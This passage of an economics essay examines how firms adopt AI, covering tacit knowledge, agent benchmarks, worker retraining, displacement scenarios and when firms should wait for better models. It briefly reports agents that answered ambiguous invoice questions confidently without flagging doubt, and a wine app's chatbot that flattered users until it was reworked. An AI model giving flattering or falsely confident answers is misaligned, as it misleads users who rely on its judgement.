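American factories with the right digital systems were more likely to use AI. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a compulsory Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 plants. Only 22.8 percent reported any use of AI in 2021, and few used it intensively. According to the 2025 paper on the same survey, 91 percent kept at least some of their information in digital form, so a lack of any digital data cannot explain why most plants did not use AI.

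Plants that used cloud computing and *predictive analytics*, statistical forecasts based on past data, also used more AI. So did larger plants and plants that closely tracked production targets and performance. Owning more computers and servers made no clear difference. A plant that tracks its production this closely has already done some of the recording that AI needs. But managers who like new technology may buy cloud computing and AI together, so the pattern does not prove that one made the other possible.

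In the survey, 43 percent of plant managers named cost as an obstacle to AI and 28 percent said they had trouble finding a use for it. Only 12 percent named lack of expertise, 9 percent employees' attitudes and about 1 percent uncertainty over regulations or standards. The cost may well include putting data in order. Plants that were more productive beforehand were no more likely to use AI. McElheran and colleagues take this as a sign that the main obstacle is a lack of organizational readiness. This is plausible, but the managers' answers fit it only loosely. Managers may see no use for AI because they have never examined their plant's processes, or because AI in 2021 had little to offer the plant.

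The survey also predates ChatGPT. Industrial AI then meant tools such as machine vision and sales forecasting, which often needed well-organized data from the plant. Current language models can read emails and scanned documents, so a firm today may need to tidy its data less, but the models cannot settle questions that the purchasing and finance departments have never agreed on.

A firm can prepare its own data and still work in a field that is not ready for AI. Zeng, Wang and Sun (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity*, studied more than 3,000 listed Chinese firms from 2016 to 2022. They rated each technical field by how often its patents also fell into an AI category. AI investment raised productivity more in fields with high ratings and could lower it in fields with low ones. At the same level of AI investment, the gap in productivity between the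 highest and lowest ratings was only 2 to 3 percent of a standard deviation.

The benefit came from progress in the field as a whole. Firms that moved their own patents toward AI-friendly fields gained nothing measurable. Drug discovery shows how this can happen. Early AI projects struggled partly because biomedical data were scattered or closed to outsiders, and larger shared databases later helped many firms at once. The ratings are of little use for understanding office work, because accounts departments do not patent the way they approve bills, and nobody outside the food company can record its arrangement with the freezer firm.

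Knowledge of how to fit AI into a firm's work may be partly tacit. *AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) traced AI specialists as they changed jobs among 16,000 American companies. Companies benefited from the AI investments of the firms they hired from, but mainly when those firms had few layers of management and experimented a lot. If manuals contained everything a specialist needed to know, the previous employer's way of working should have mattered less.

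### AI agents and hidden facts

*Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI agents cope with facts that no document states. The agents answer questions about an imaginary financial technology company with 250 customers, 3,000 support requests and 3,506 recorded calls. One question is what discount the company owes a particular customer for poor service. The contract record shows zero, but at the end of a recorded call, a salesperson promises 5 percent for each month in which the customer had to make an urgent support request, up to 15 percent. The agent has to find this promise and count the months.

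Each agent tried eight such questions three times. For comparison, the researchers asked 27 questions whose rules were stated in the question itself or in a company document. The table gives the results for agents that could write and run code.

| Model | Correct on written rules, out of 27 | Correct on hidden facts, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 24 | 12 |
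| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | 0 |

Four models did about equally well when the rules were available, but their results differed widely when the agent had to discover what the company relied on. Code helped a lot with the first set of questions, raising GPT-6 Astra's score from 8 to 24, but it did not help with hidden facts. Claude Fable 5.1 did slightly better on those without code, with 18 correct answers.

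Without code, Claude Fable 5.1 answered correctly every time someone had stated the rule on a call. But all the agents together were right in only 1 of 72 attempts at two questions that required choosing between similar records. In one of these, a customer had signed one of several renewal offers, and the only way to tell which was to check which offer was still valid on the day of signing. The strongest agents searched less on these two questions than on any others and never declined to answer. An agent that handled invoices this way might pay the wrong amount without alerting anyone.

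A new employee who is unsure will probably ask a colleague. *Knowledge Activation* (2026), a paper on giving software agents a firm's know-how, treats the agents' inability to ask for clarification as a basic limitation. A firm can give an agent someone to ask, but this helps only if the agent notices that it is missing something.

Gruenbaum and colleagues work for Eon, which makes the benchmark, and they did not measure how well people do on it. They think the missing knowledge is a handful of facts that an employee picks up in the first weeks. If so, a firm could write down much of what AI needs for one process fairly quickly. They have not yet tested whether such notes would close the gap. Every answer also leaves some trace in their imaginary company's data, and a real company can't count on that.

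Tests on real office work are harder to interpret. *EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turned records of workplace sessions into 852 tasks. The best of 32 combinations of model and agent program scored 0.663 on 120 tasks that people had checked. That combination used GPT-5.5, which is older than the strongest models in the other test. Each task came with files recovered from the original session, so a low score need not mean that the agent lacked unwritten knowledge.

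### Learning a skill from examples

Ordinary software follows instructions that a programmer wrote, so tacit knowledge was a barrier to automation. Machine learning may not need anyone to state what they know, because a model trained on examples can pick up patterns that experts never described.

The best-known evidence comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which studied 5,172 customer support workers, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. An AI tool suggested replies, and the workers chose whether to use them. Its developers had trained it on past chats labeled with how they ended and whether the worker was a top performer. The tool could therefore learn habits that managers found hard to describe, such as when to ask another question before suggesting a solution.

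Workers received the tool at different times, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, partly because only two trainers ran the introductory sessions. The researchers could compare workers who had the tool with those still waiting for it, and each worker's results before and after getting it. With the tool, workers solved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. The least skilled fifth solved 36 percent more, while the most skilled fifth solved no more than before and the quality of their work fell slightly. New workers with the tool did as well after two months as workers without it did after more than six.

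Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked at times when the tool stopped working. During these outages, workers who had used it for about three months still finished chats faster than before they received it. The estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that the tool had taught people some of what the best workers knew. The wording of less skilled workers' chats also moved closer to that of the most skilled.

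The tool used an early model in OpenAI's GPT series, about two years before ChatGPT was released. Current models would probably make better suggestions and need fewer examples, so the study may understate what AI can learn from recorded work. The study does not show that AI could have done the job alone, since workers followed only 38 percent of the suggestions.

The company also didn't depend on workers to volunteer what they knew, because it already had their chats. This largely avoids the problem of staff who lose out by sharing their knowledge. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ask whether firms should pay workers for this data. The best workers came to follow the tool's suggestions more often, even though their own answers were slightly better. This could leave future versions of the tool with fewer good examples of how to solve new problems.

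### Decisions that leave no record

Support chats are unusually good training material because the whole conversation is written down and the company soon finds out whether the customer's problem is solved. The database record of the freezer bill shows that the company paid $10,600, but not why the clerk waited two days before sending the bill for approval. If the payment was a mistake, the company may never find out. A model trained on such records could learn to copy the clerk's usual decisions without learning which ones were right.

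The tool shortened chats by about 10 percent on the most common topics, 14 percent on moderately rare ones and 11 percent on the rarest. Workers needed less help with common problems, such as resetting a password, because they already knew how to solve them. On the rarest topics, the tool may have had too few examples to learn from, and it made no suggestion when it had too little data.

But even the rarest topics made up 10 percent of three million chats, or about 300,000. Many business decisions are far less common. Suppose the food company decides four times a year whether to keep paying a supplier in advance when that supplier may be going bankrupt. A manager usually settles this by phone. If the company started recording the reasons today, it would take five years to collect 20 examples, however much it spent. A software firm with 100 such customers could collect 20 in less than three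 weeks if they all agreed to share them. Those examples would help a model judge bankruptcy risk, but they would not show which supplier the food company has privately promised to support.

The company could also write imaginary cases and ask the manager to decide them. People who cannot explain how they judge can often still decide a case, so this could produce examples in days. The examples would leave out whatever the manager picks up beyond the written facts, such as how a supplier sounds on the phone. A current model may need few examples or none, because it already contains a good deal of general knowledge about bankruptcy and accounting. It would mostly lack facts about this company, and strong models can often use such facts once someone has stated them, as they did with the promises on recorded calls.

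Von Hippel argues that firms have more reason to make information easy to transfer if they expect to transfer it often. Few will do this for a decision that comes up a few times a year, so people may go on making such decisions long after AI has taken over the routine work. This need not delay the economy-wide transition, because Davidson's impact takeoff ends when firms use AI for more than 95 percent of economic tasks, and people could still be making some rare decisions at that point. The delay would be longer if a firm could not tell in advance which cases were rare and so had to keep people involved in all of them.

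## How fast workers can retrain during partial automation

As long as people still do part of the work, output depends on how quickly they can learn. Staff who keep their jobs have to learn to work with AI, as when a claims handler learns when to distrust an AI summary. If they learn slowly, firms gain little from the AI they already use. People who lose their tasks to AI have to move to tasks that still need people, often in another occupation, and too few people do the work that AI cannot do yet if this move is slow.

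### Too few people for the remaining tasks

Imagine an economy of 100 workers, 50 of whom check documents while the other 50 care for patients. If *a* is the amount of checking and *b* is the amount of care, output is

4 / (1/*a* + 1/*b*)

With 50 units of each, output is 100. This is a CES formula, so extra checking only partly makes up for a shortage of care. AI then takes over the checking and does four times as much of it. Output now depends on how many of the 50 displaced workers have learned to care for patients:

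| Displaced workers now providing care | Output with four times as much checking | Output with unlimited checking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | 200 |
| 25 | 218 | 300 |
| 50 | 267 | 400 |

If nobody retrains, even unlimited checking only doubles output, because patients still get 50 units of care. GATE can be set so that displaced workers change tasks at once (the bottom row) or never (the top row).

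The speed of retraining limits output only while some tasks still require people. If robots later take over the care as well, and provide four times as much of it as the original 50 carers did, output reaches 400 even if none of the displaced workers ever retrained.

### Learning to run a new technology

An employee can learn to use an AI tool within months, as new customer support workers did in Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study. But these workers only had to judge suggested replies, and their employer had already built the tool into the chat system.

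A whole workplace may need much longer to get the most out of new equipment. *1974* (Greenwood and Yorukoglu, 1997) describes a cotton mill in Lowell, Massachusetts, that added no machinery between 1836 and 1856. Its output per work hour still grew 2.3 percent a year, or more than half over the two decades, presumably because people kept finding better ways to run the same machines.

Greenwood and Yorukoglu built a model of how plants learn to use new equipment to explain why American productivity growth slowed after 1974, just as equipment began to improve faster. In the model, a new plant starts below its full potential. It closes part of the gap each period by employing skilled workers to work out how to use the equipment, and progress gets harder as the gap shrinks. The faster equipment improves, the less people know about the latest version and the further below its potential a new plant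 starts. A new plant starts closer to its potential if many others already use the technology.

Skilled workers are scarce in the model because people decide only once, when they are young, whether to acquire skills. A plant's need for these workers is partly temporary. In American data that Greenwood and Yorukoglu cite, skilled workers' share of the wage bill was 0.78 percentage points lower for each additional year in the equipment's average age.

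They then simulated the arrival of a new technology that raises the rate at which equipment improves from 3 to 5 percent a year. Eight years passed before any plant adopted it, and about 24 before half the plants used it. Even at the old rate of 3 percent, plants spent the equivalent of about 9 percent of GDP on learning, which official statistics would leave out. That is close to the economist Boyan Jovanovic's rough estimate that adopting new technology costs 10 percent of GDP.

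These lags are only illustrative, because Greenwood and Yorukoglu did not choose the model's parameters to match American data. Firms also spent the first eight years waiting for the new technology to become good enough to adopt, so at most the remaining 16 years count as deployment lag.

### Moving to another occupation

Displaced workers can move more easily if the new work resembles the old. *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, 2024) compares how American men changed occupations after 1900, when electricity and assembly lines transformed factories, and after 1980, when information technology spread. It uses census data to rank occupations by how many of their workers were in the industries that benefited most from each technology, then tracks employment in those occupations for about 40 years.

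After 1900, employment in the occupations most common in manufacturing grew quickly. Men over 30 moved into them almost as readily as younger men, whose response was only 21 percent larger. After 1980, pay in the occupations most tied to information technology rose within a decade, but their share of employment did not grow until after 2000. Nearly all of that growth came from men under 30. Employers evidently wanted more of these workers long before they could get them, so slow demand does not explain the delay.

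Adão and colleagues attribute the difference to skills. They compared occupations by their mix of manual, routine and cognitive tasks. By this measure, factory jobs in 1900 were about as similar to the rest of the economy as other jobs were, but the occupations that gained from information technology, such as scientist and manager, were unusually different. A farmhand could therefore become a factory worker more easily than a factory worker could become a scientist. When experienced workers cannot make the move, adjustment takes longer because it depends on young people choosing the new work.

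The comparison has weaknesses. No detailed data exist on what people did at work in 1900, so the researchers assumed that occupations ranked much as they did in 1980. They also left out women. But they found the same pattern for information technology in 17 developed countries, where employment in the occupations that used the technology most grew faster among the young.

Workers displaced by AI may have to move to occupations it hardly affects, whereas information technology drew people toward occupations that used it. An accountant who has to become an electrician faces at least as large a change as the workers who moved into those occupations.

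In the 1920s and 1930s, AT&T began replacing telephone operators with mechanical switching on a large scale, converting different cities at different times. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used these differences in timing to study the effect on young women's employment. Women who entered the labor market after their city's conversion were as likely to have jobs as young women had been before it. Growth in clerical and service work, including some new kinds of jobs, made up for the lost operator positions.

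Women who were already operators did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross used genealogical records to track the same women across successive censuses. A decade later, operators whose city had automated were more likely to have lower-paid work or no job. Marriage and childbirth did not increase among displaced operators, so starting a family does not explain why more of them stopped working. A newspaper quoted in Broadstreet's *Adjusting to Automation* had made light of the 1925 layoffs in Indianapolis because 25 of the 250 women who lost their jobs were about to marry.

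Total employment recovered mainly because younger women took different jobs. AT&T's slow pace of automation probably helped, since it gave local employers time to create other work. AI, by contrast, could displace people in every city at about the same time.

### The capacity to retrain

Economists tend to favor retraining as a response to displacement, and experts surveyed in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) strongly supported it. But support for the policy is not evidence of how many people such programs could retrain in a year.

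*Too Fast to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models an economy in which displaced workers enter retraining programs with limited capacity. In the model, faster AI adoption displaces the same number of people over a shorter period. For example, if programs can retrain 100,000 people a year and AI displaces 500,000 over five years, nobody has to wait long. If AI displaces all of them in one year, the last will finish retraining about four years after losing their jobs. In the model, overloaded programs cause some people to leave the workforce for good.

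A lack of training capacity can also limit how fast staff learn to work with AI, as the shortage of trainers did in the customer support study. A company can hire more trainers for a simple tool within months, but expanding a country's nursing schools would take much longer.

AI has so far done little to test how fast workers can retrain. According to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of American workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed.

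### Three scenarios with job search

Korinek and colleagues model what would happen to the American economy up to 2030 if AI displaced many more people, including how long displaced workers would spend looking for jobs. The model, which Anthropic published, divides workers into two groups. Sixty-two percent work in *cognitive occupations*, which include management, professional, sales and office work. The model leaves out advances in robotics, so AI does not directly affect the rest, who work in occupations such as construction and electrical work.

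All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026. They differ in how much AI can do, how widely people use it and how hard it is for displaced workers to find other jobs. The top four rows of the table are assumptions and the rest are results.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work actually done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
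| Productivity gain where people or firms use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |

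Without AI, GDP would grow by 2 percent a year and unemployment would stay at 3.8 percent. AI creates one new task for cognitive workers for every two it automates in the modest scenario, one for every four in the substantial scenario, and none in the extreme scenario.

As AI takes over tasks, employers need fewer cognitive workers. In the model, wages fall only half of the way each year to the level at which employers would keep everyone, so employers lay some workers off. These workers look for both cognitive and other jobs, but in the modest scenario their search for other jobs is only 17 percent as effective as their search for cognitive ones. Korinek and colleagues derived this figure from job changes in 2010–2019, when 19 percent of unemployed cognitive workers who found a job moved out of cognitive work.

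Among cognitive workers who found work, 28 percent of sales and office workers left the cognitive group, compared with 10 percent of managers and professionals. Because of this difference, and because switching may be harder when many people try at once, the researchers lowered the effectiveness of searching in the other group to 8 percent in the substantial scenario and 4 percent in the extreme one. Employers in growing occupations also advertise only some of the positions they want to fill each month, because they have limited capacity to recruit and train.

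Ordinary Americans also expect job changes to be slow. In an August 2026 survey, 10,980 adults were told that finding a new job normally takes about three months. The median respondent thought that someone displaced by AI in 2030 would need about eight months to find work in a new occupation.

### How much slow job changes reduce growth

The paper's equations can be used to calculate what would happen if displaced workers could move freely between the two groups, a case the paper does not report. In the extreme scenario, GDP in 2030 would be about 44 percent higher than without AI, instead of 32 percent. At that scenario's growth rate, the economy would take about half a year to make up the difference. In the substantial scenario, free movement would raise the gain only from 8.3 percent to about 9 percent.

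Most of the loss in the extreme scenario comes from people staying in occupations that need them less. Korinek and colleagues also ran this scenario with cognitive wages that adjust immediately. Unemployment among cognitive workers was then only 2.6 percent, but GDP was still only 36.6 percent higher than without AI, compared with 29.2 percent higher when cognitive wages adjusted very slowly. With immediate adjustment, nearly all cognitive workers kept their jobs, at wages 42 percent lower than without AI, while other occupations were so short of people that their wages were 70 percent higher.

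The supply of capital has a larger effect. GDP in the extreme scenario is 21 percent higher than without AI if investors provide little more capital when returns rise, and 43 percent higher if they provide as much as firms want at the usual return.

The model may understate the cost of retraining because it includes the search for a job but not the learning that follows. In the model, a software engineer who becomes an electrician is immediately as productive as any other electrician. On the other hand, young people in the model join each group in proportion to its size, even when cognitive jobs are disappearing. In reality, many would probably choose other work, as they did when information technology spread.

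But young people could not make the whole adjustment alone. If a working life lasts 40 years, about a fortieth of workers retire each year. Even if no young person took a cognitive job, retirements would take almost nine years to reduce cognitive employment by 21.5 percent. In the extreme scenario, cognitive employment falls that much in three and a half years, so many experienced workers would have to change occupations.

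Workers might not need to retrain. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, some of the economists who reviewed its model questioned whether the occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all. Others thought its extreme scenario was better understood as a thought experiment. *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment* (Wang and Wong, 2026) is more pessimistic about workers. In its model, AI learns from employees and displaces them if they cannot agree on new terms with their employer. Productivity triples but employment falls by 23 percent, with half of the loss in the first five years. Total output would still more than double, so rapid growth is possible even with large job losses.

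### Faster learning and shorter-lived skills

AI may also help people learn faster, as it did in customer support. An AI tutor could explain a wiring diagram to a trainee electrician at any hour and adapt to what the trainee already knows, but it could not replace all of the practice on real buildings. Employers can shorten training further by teaching newcomers only one part of a job, as American factories did in the Second World War.

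Automation can increase the amount some workers have to learn. Greenwood and Yorukoglu report that someone who had grown up in a mill needed three months to learn to operate a spinning mule, a machine that made cotton thread, whether it was the hand-worked version or the later automatic one. Learning to maintain the hand-worked mule took three years, and the automatic one seven. AI could have a similar effect if anyone can use it for routine work but only an expert can tell when it is wrong.

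Rapid progress can also make skills obsolete before workers benefit much from them. The economists Hornstein and Krusell argued in 1996 that when equipment improves faster, more of the economy's resources go into equipment that people have not yet learned to use well. Average know-how then falls, which can temporarily lower measured productivity.

The same problem can discourage individual workers from retraining. Suppose a claims handler has to give up $50,000 in pay during a year of training for a job that pays $15,000 a year more. The handler would need more than three years in the new job to recover the lost pay, so retraining is a bad investment if AI is likely to take over that job after two years. If an AI tutor cuts the training to six months, the handler loses $25,000 and recovers it in 20 months, which makes retraining worthwhile.

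If many people decide not to retrain because they expect AI to take over the remaining tasks soon, those tasks will be short of workers. But if they are right, the shortage will not last long. Slow retraining would reduce output most if AI displaced many office workers within a few years and robots then needed another decade to learn physical work.

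## When it pays a firm to wait for better AI

Like a worker who retrains, a firm that reorganizes takes the risk that better AI may soon make the effort obsolete. An insurer could spend a year redesigning its claims work around today's models, only for next year's models to need a different design, and it could not recover the money it had spent. When a cost can't be recovered and something better is coming, a firm can gain by waiting. Economists call the benefit of keeping the choice open the *option value* of waiting.

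In *On technological expectations* (1976, reprinted 1983), the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued that economists had neglected expectations of better technology as a reason for slow adoption. He pointed out that behavior can look irrational if we assume people expected no further change, but make sense once we know what they did expect. A manager who turns down a profitable machine may think that a better one is about to go on sale.

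### One insurer over five years

Suppose reorganizing costs an insurer 100. With today's AI the new arrangement yields 30 a year, and with next year's AI it will yield 60. The insurer plans five years ahead, and the example leaves out interest for simplicity.

Grenadier and Weiss (1997) studied choices of this kind in *Investment in technological innovations*. A working paper with the same approach, *Optimal migration strategies firms facing technological innovations*, names four strategies. The table applies them to the insurer.

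| Strategy | What the insurer does | Calculation | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy-and-hold | Adopts now and never upgrades | 5 × 30 − 100 | 50 |
| Leapfrog | Skips today's AI and adopts next year's | 4 × 60 − 100 | 140 |
| Compulsive | Adopts now and pays 100 again next year | 30 + 4 × 60 − 200 | 70 |
| Compulsive, cheap second change | Adopts now and pays only 20 next year | 30 + 4 × 60 − 120 | 150 |
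| Laggard | Waits a year, then adopts today's AI | 4 × 30 − 100 | 20 |

The laggard's strategy makes sense only if the older technology becomes much cheaper. Here the strategy would be worse than leapfrogging even if the reorganization were free.

An insurer that adopts in both years earns 30 more in the first year than one that waits until the second, but it also has to pay for a second change. The two are otherwise the same, so the insurer should start now if the first year's gain exceeds the cost of redoing the work. The size of next year's improvement does not affect this comparison, as long as it is large enough that the insurer will want the new AI either way.

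An insurer that starts now also spends the first 100 a year earlier, which costs another 10 at 10 percent interest. With a second change costing 20, the first year's gain would have to exceed 30 to justify starting now.

If the second change costs 100, a fairly small improvement justifies waiting. Leapfrogging beats buy-and-hold once next year's AI yields more than 37.5, which is 25 percent more than today's. Waiting can be worthwhile even if the improvement is uncertain. Suppose next year's AI will yield either 60 or no more than today's. Waiting nets 140 if the better AI arrives and 20 if it does not, while adopting now nets 70 if it arrives and 50 if it does not. On average, the insurer does better to wait if the chance of better AI is above 30 percent.

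### How much AI must offer before a firm commits

The usual rule in business is to go ahead with any project that is worth more than it costs. Farzin, Huisman and Kort (1998), in *Optimal Timing of Technology Adoption*, studied what a firm should do if it cannot reverse its choice and does not know how soon improvements will come or how large they will be. Hoppe (2002) explains in a survey of this research, *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, that a firm that can adopt only once should wait for a higher value than the usual rule requires. Ulrich Doraszelski later showed that this also holds if the firm can switch technologies a limited number of times.

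A simple case without uncertainty shows where the higher threshold comes from. Let *V* be the total value of adopting the best AI now available, *I* the cost of adopting it, *r* the interest rate and *μ* the yearly rate at which *V* grows as AI improves. Waiting a year raises the value by *μV* but delays a profit of *V* − *I*, which costs *r*(*V* − *I*). The firm should adopt once the cost of delay is at least as large as the benefit, which happens when

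*V* = *I* × *r*/(*r* − *μ*)

If AI is not improving, *μ* is zero and the firm adopts as soon as *V* reaches *I*. At 10 percent interest, the firm should wait until adoption is worth twice its cost if *V* grows 5 percent a year, and five times its cost if *V* grows 8 percent a year. If *V* grows faster than the interest rate, the firm should wait until progress slows.

That last result depends heavily on the firm having only one chance to buy. Smith and Ulu (2012), in *Technology Adoption with Uncertain Future Costs and Quality*, compare this case with one where buyers can upgrade whenever they like, which they consider more realistic. A buyer who can upgrade should take any technology that pays for itself immediately, because the buyer then starts the next period with more money and better technology, while a buyer with only one chance may be right to refuse the same offer. AI is closer to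 the case with upgrades, so for a firm deciding whether to wait, the price of the next upgrade matters more than the speed of progress.

Scientists who run long computations face a simpler version of the problem. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999) calculates when they should delay a computation because chips are getting faster. If computing power at a given price doubles every 18 months, any job that takes less than 26 months on today's machines should start today. A job that takes 41 months finishes about three months sooner if the scientists wait a year and then buy a new computer. But the scientists lose nothing by waiting, because a computation produces nothing useful until it ends, whereas an insurer that waits a year to adopt AI loses that year's gain.

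### What survives a change of model

The cost of redoing the work depends on what the firm bought the first time, because some purchases are as useful with next year's model as with this year's.

| What the firm builds | What happens when the model changes |
|---|---|
| Clean and connected data | Keeps its value |
| Access rights and privacy rules | Mostly keep their value, though a new supplier may need new terms |
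| Test cases with agreed answers | Keep their value, since the firm needs them to check the new model |
| A record of the process and its exceptions | Keeps its value |
| Prompts worded for one model | Often need rewriting |
| Software that works around one model's weaknesses | Becomes useless if the new model lacks them |
| Human checks placed where the old model made mistakes | May now be in the wrong place |

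CellarTracker, an app for wine collectors, spent six weeks getting an overly polite chatbot to give honest opinions, according to a news story carried by LexisNexis. A more candid model would make most of that work unnecessary, but a set of wines with honest verdicts would still be useful for testing it. An insurer that trains its own small model on past claims, as Mo and colleagues did, can reuse the cleaned claims for its next model but has to repeat the training.

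Some evidence suggests that earlier digital investments help firms adopt AI. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) finds that firms that took up remote work invested in technical skills and better coordination, and that firms with these capabilities were more likely to adopt generative AI where their work was suited to it. The study measures adoption by whether job advertisements mention generative AI, so it may miss firms that trained existing staff.

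In the example, a second change costs 20 instead of 100 if 80 of the original spending went on things that last. Those things also take time to build. Suppose the insurer needs a year to put its data in order, write tests and settle its rules. If it starts now, it can use next year's AI as soon as it arrives and still net 140. If it waits a year, it cannot use the new AI until the third year and nets only 3 × 60 − 100, or 80. The prospect of better AI is therefore a good reason to delay the 20 that depends on the model, but not the other 80.

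### Reasons to start anyway

A firm can learn from a small trial without committing to full deployment. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that chooses between deploying AI fully, running a pilot and waiting. A pilot earns nothing directly, but it makes the firm better at using later AI. A firm that deploys fully gets only part of next year's improvement in AI unless it pays to reorganize again. The table gives the value of each choice in Tewari's numerical example, in which today's AI has a value of 1 and full deployment costs 2.

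| Expected value of next year's AI | Share of the improvement captured | Deploy | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.10 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| 2.4 | 90% | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.16 |

In the second row, where the firm expects faster progress, full deployment becomes profitable but falls further behind the pilot. Tewari calls this the "AI waiting paradox". The paradox disappears in the third row, where the firm has built its system so that new models are easy to swap in.

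Tewari works for an investment firm that specializes in AI and describes the numbers as illustrative. They favor pilots, because a pilot costs 6 percent as much as full deployment but the firm learns twice as much from it. If the firm learned only as much from a pilot as from full deployment, waiting would be the best choice in the first row, but the pilot would still be best in the second. Tewari stresses that a pilot is worth little if its lessons apply to only one model. A useful pilot might show, for example, which exceptions need human judgment or whether the firm can lawfully use its own data.

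Firms also learn from full deployment, and in Grenadier and Weiss's model those that adopt one technology get more out of the next. Two firms facing the same choice may therefore decide differently because of what each did before. Suppose the insurer's first year with AI would teach it enough to earn an extra 10 a year from the better version, or 40 over four years. Adopting now and paying 100 again for the second change would then net 110 instead of 70, which is still less than the 140 from waiting. But the insurer would now start immediately if the second change cost less than 70, whereas without the learning it would have to cost less than 30.

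Rivals may force a firm to adopt sooner. In the original example, an insurer that has to pay 100 twice would start now if waiting a year would lose it customers worth more than 70. Hoppe describes models in which two firms each try to adopt just before the other, until adoption comes so early that being first is no longer an advantage. But a firm can also wait and let a rival pay to test the technology. In one of Hoppe's models, a slight fall in the chance that the technology works can make firms compete to adopt second rather than first.

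The evidence on rivals is mixed. American daily newspapers in the 1960s were less likely to buy offset presses if their local competitor had closed, which suggests that competition had encouraged adoption. A British study of computer-controlled machine tools found little sign that firms responded to how many others had already adopted. Almost half of the companies that pioneered new products across 50 markets failed, and later entrants did better on average. However, reorganizing an accounts department is less risky than launching a new product.

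### Whether firms are waiting for better AI

Firms responded to expected improvements in at least one earlier technology. Weiss (1994), in *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption*, tested Rosenberg's argument on circuit board manufacturers deciding whether to adopt a new way of attaching components. According to Hoppe, uncertainty about further progress discouraged them from adopting the version already on sale. Manufacturers with more skill and knowledge were also less inclined to adopt early, perhaps because they were better at judging what further progress to expect.

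There is little evidence that firms are postponing AI projects for this reason. The closest is a 2026 study by Gandhi and colleagues, summarized by Tewari, which found that firms whose workers were more exposed to generative AI cut their investment after a widely used AI assistant went public in late 2022. Gandhi and colleagues interpret this as firms waiting until they knew more. But the firms could have been uncertain about their own future as well as about the next model, and a cut in investment doesn't necessarily mean they postponed AI projects.

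BNN Bloomberg's *Business leaders agree AI is the future* (2025) reports that Forrester, a market research firm, predicted companies would postpone about a quarter of their planned 2026 AI spending by a year. The Forrester analyst quoted in the article attributed the expected delay to how slowly people change, not to the prospect of better models. S&P Global (2025) reports that the share of companies abandoning most of their AI projects before production rose from 17 to 42 percent. Abandoning a failed project is different from postponing a working one, although some of these companies may try again with a later model.

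Other surveys suggest that most large companies were not waiting to invest in AI. TechSpot's *Most CEOs are ready to spend even more on AI in 2026* reports that 68 percent of the more than 350 chief executives surveyed by the advisory firm Teneo in late 2025 planned to spend more on AI in 2026, even though fewer than half of current projects had paid off. Axios' *The AI timing trap* (2026) reports a BCG survey of 625 chief executives and board members in which 60 percent of the chief executives said their boards were rushing AI. Those executives might prefer to wait, but their boards are pressing them to move faster.

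Spending figures cannot show whether firms are waiting for better AI, because a firm that follows Tewari's advice would spend money on pilots while delaying full deployment. Researchers would need to track individual projects to see whether firms delayed the parts that depend on a particular model while continuing with the parts that will stay useful after it is replaced. They would also need to ask managers why they delayed, since firms may delay because returns are weak or because they expect AI to improve.

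### A slow start and then a rush

If firms wait, faster progress in AI can reduce adoption at first. With no expected improvement, the insurer in the example would adopt today's AI and net 50. Once it expects the yield to double next year, it does better to wait, unless it can redo the work cheaply. The insurer then automates fewer tasks for now, even though AI has become more valuable to it.

The cost of waiting grows as AI improves. If the yield doubles every year, the insurer gives up 30 by waiting in the first year, 60 in the second and 120 in the third. By the third year it should start even if it has to pay 100 to redo everything a year later. All insurers can buy the same models, so many may reach this point at about the same time. News that progress is slowing could also lead many firms to start at once, because they would all lose their reason to wait.

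American steelmakers adopted the basic oxygen furnace in roughly this pattern. The furnace dates from 1949, but no major American producer used it until 1964. It accounted for 12 percent of the country's steel capacity in 1968 and 80 percent in 1980. Hoppe reports Doraszelski's argument that steelmakers may have been waiting until the furnace had improved enough. They also had older furnaces that still worked, which could explain much of the delay even if they weren't waiting for a better version.

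With AI, waiting would lengthen the deployment lag for tasks that become automatable early and shorten it for later ones, so the impact takeoff would start later and take less time. How much less would depend on what firms did while they waited. Firms that had prepared their data, tests and rules could start using the new AI quickly. Any that had done nothing would still have to reorganize, and they would all need the same specialists and trainers at once, which would add to the cost of changing fast.

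## What the data on AI use show so far

The first direct evidence on whether AI follows a J-curve comes from the many firms that have already adopted it. American manufacturers that used AI before ChatGPT became less productive at first, but the survivors later grew slightly faster than other manufacturers. Evidence on the language models and agents that firms now use covers a shorter period and is harder to interpret.

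### American factories before ChatGPT

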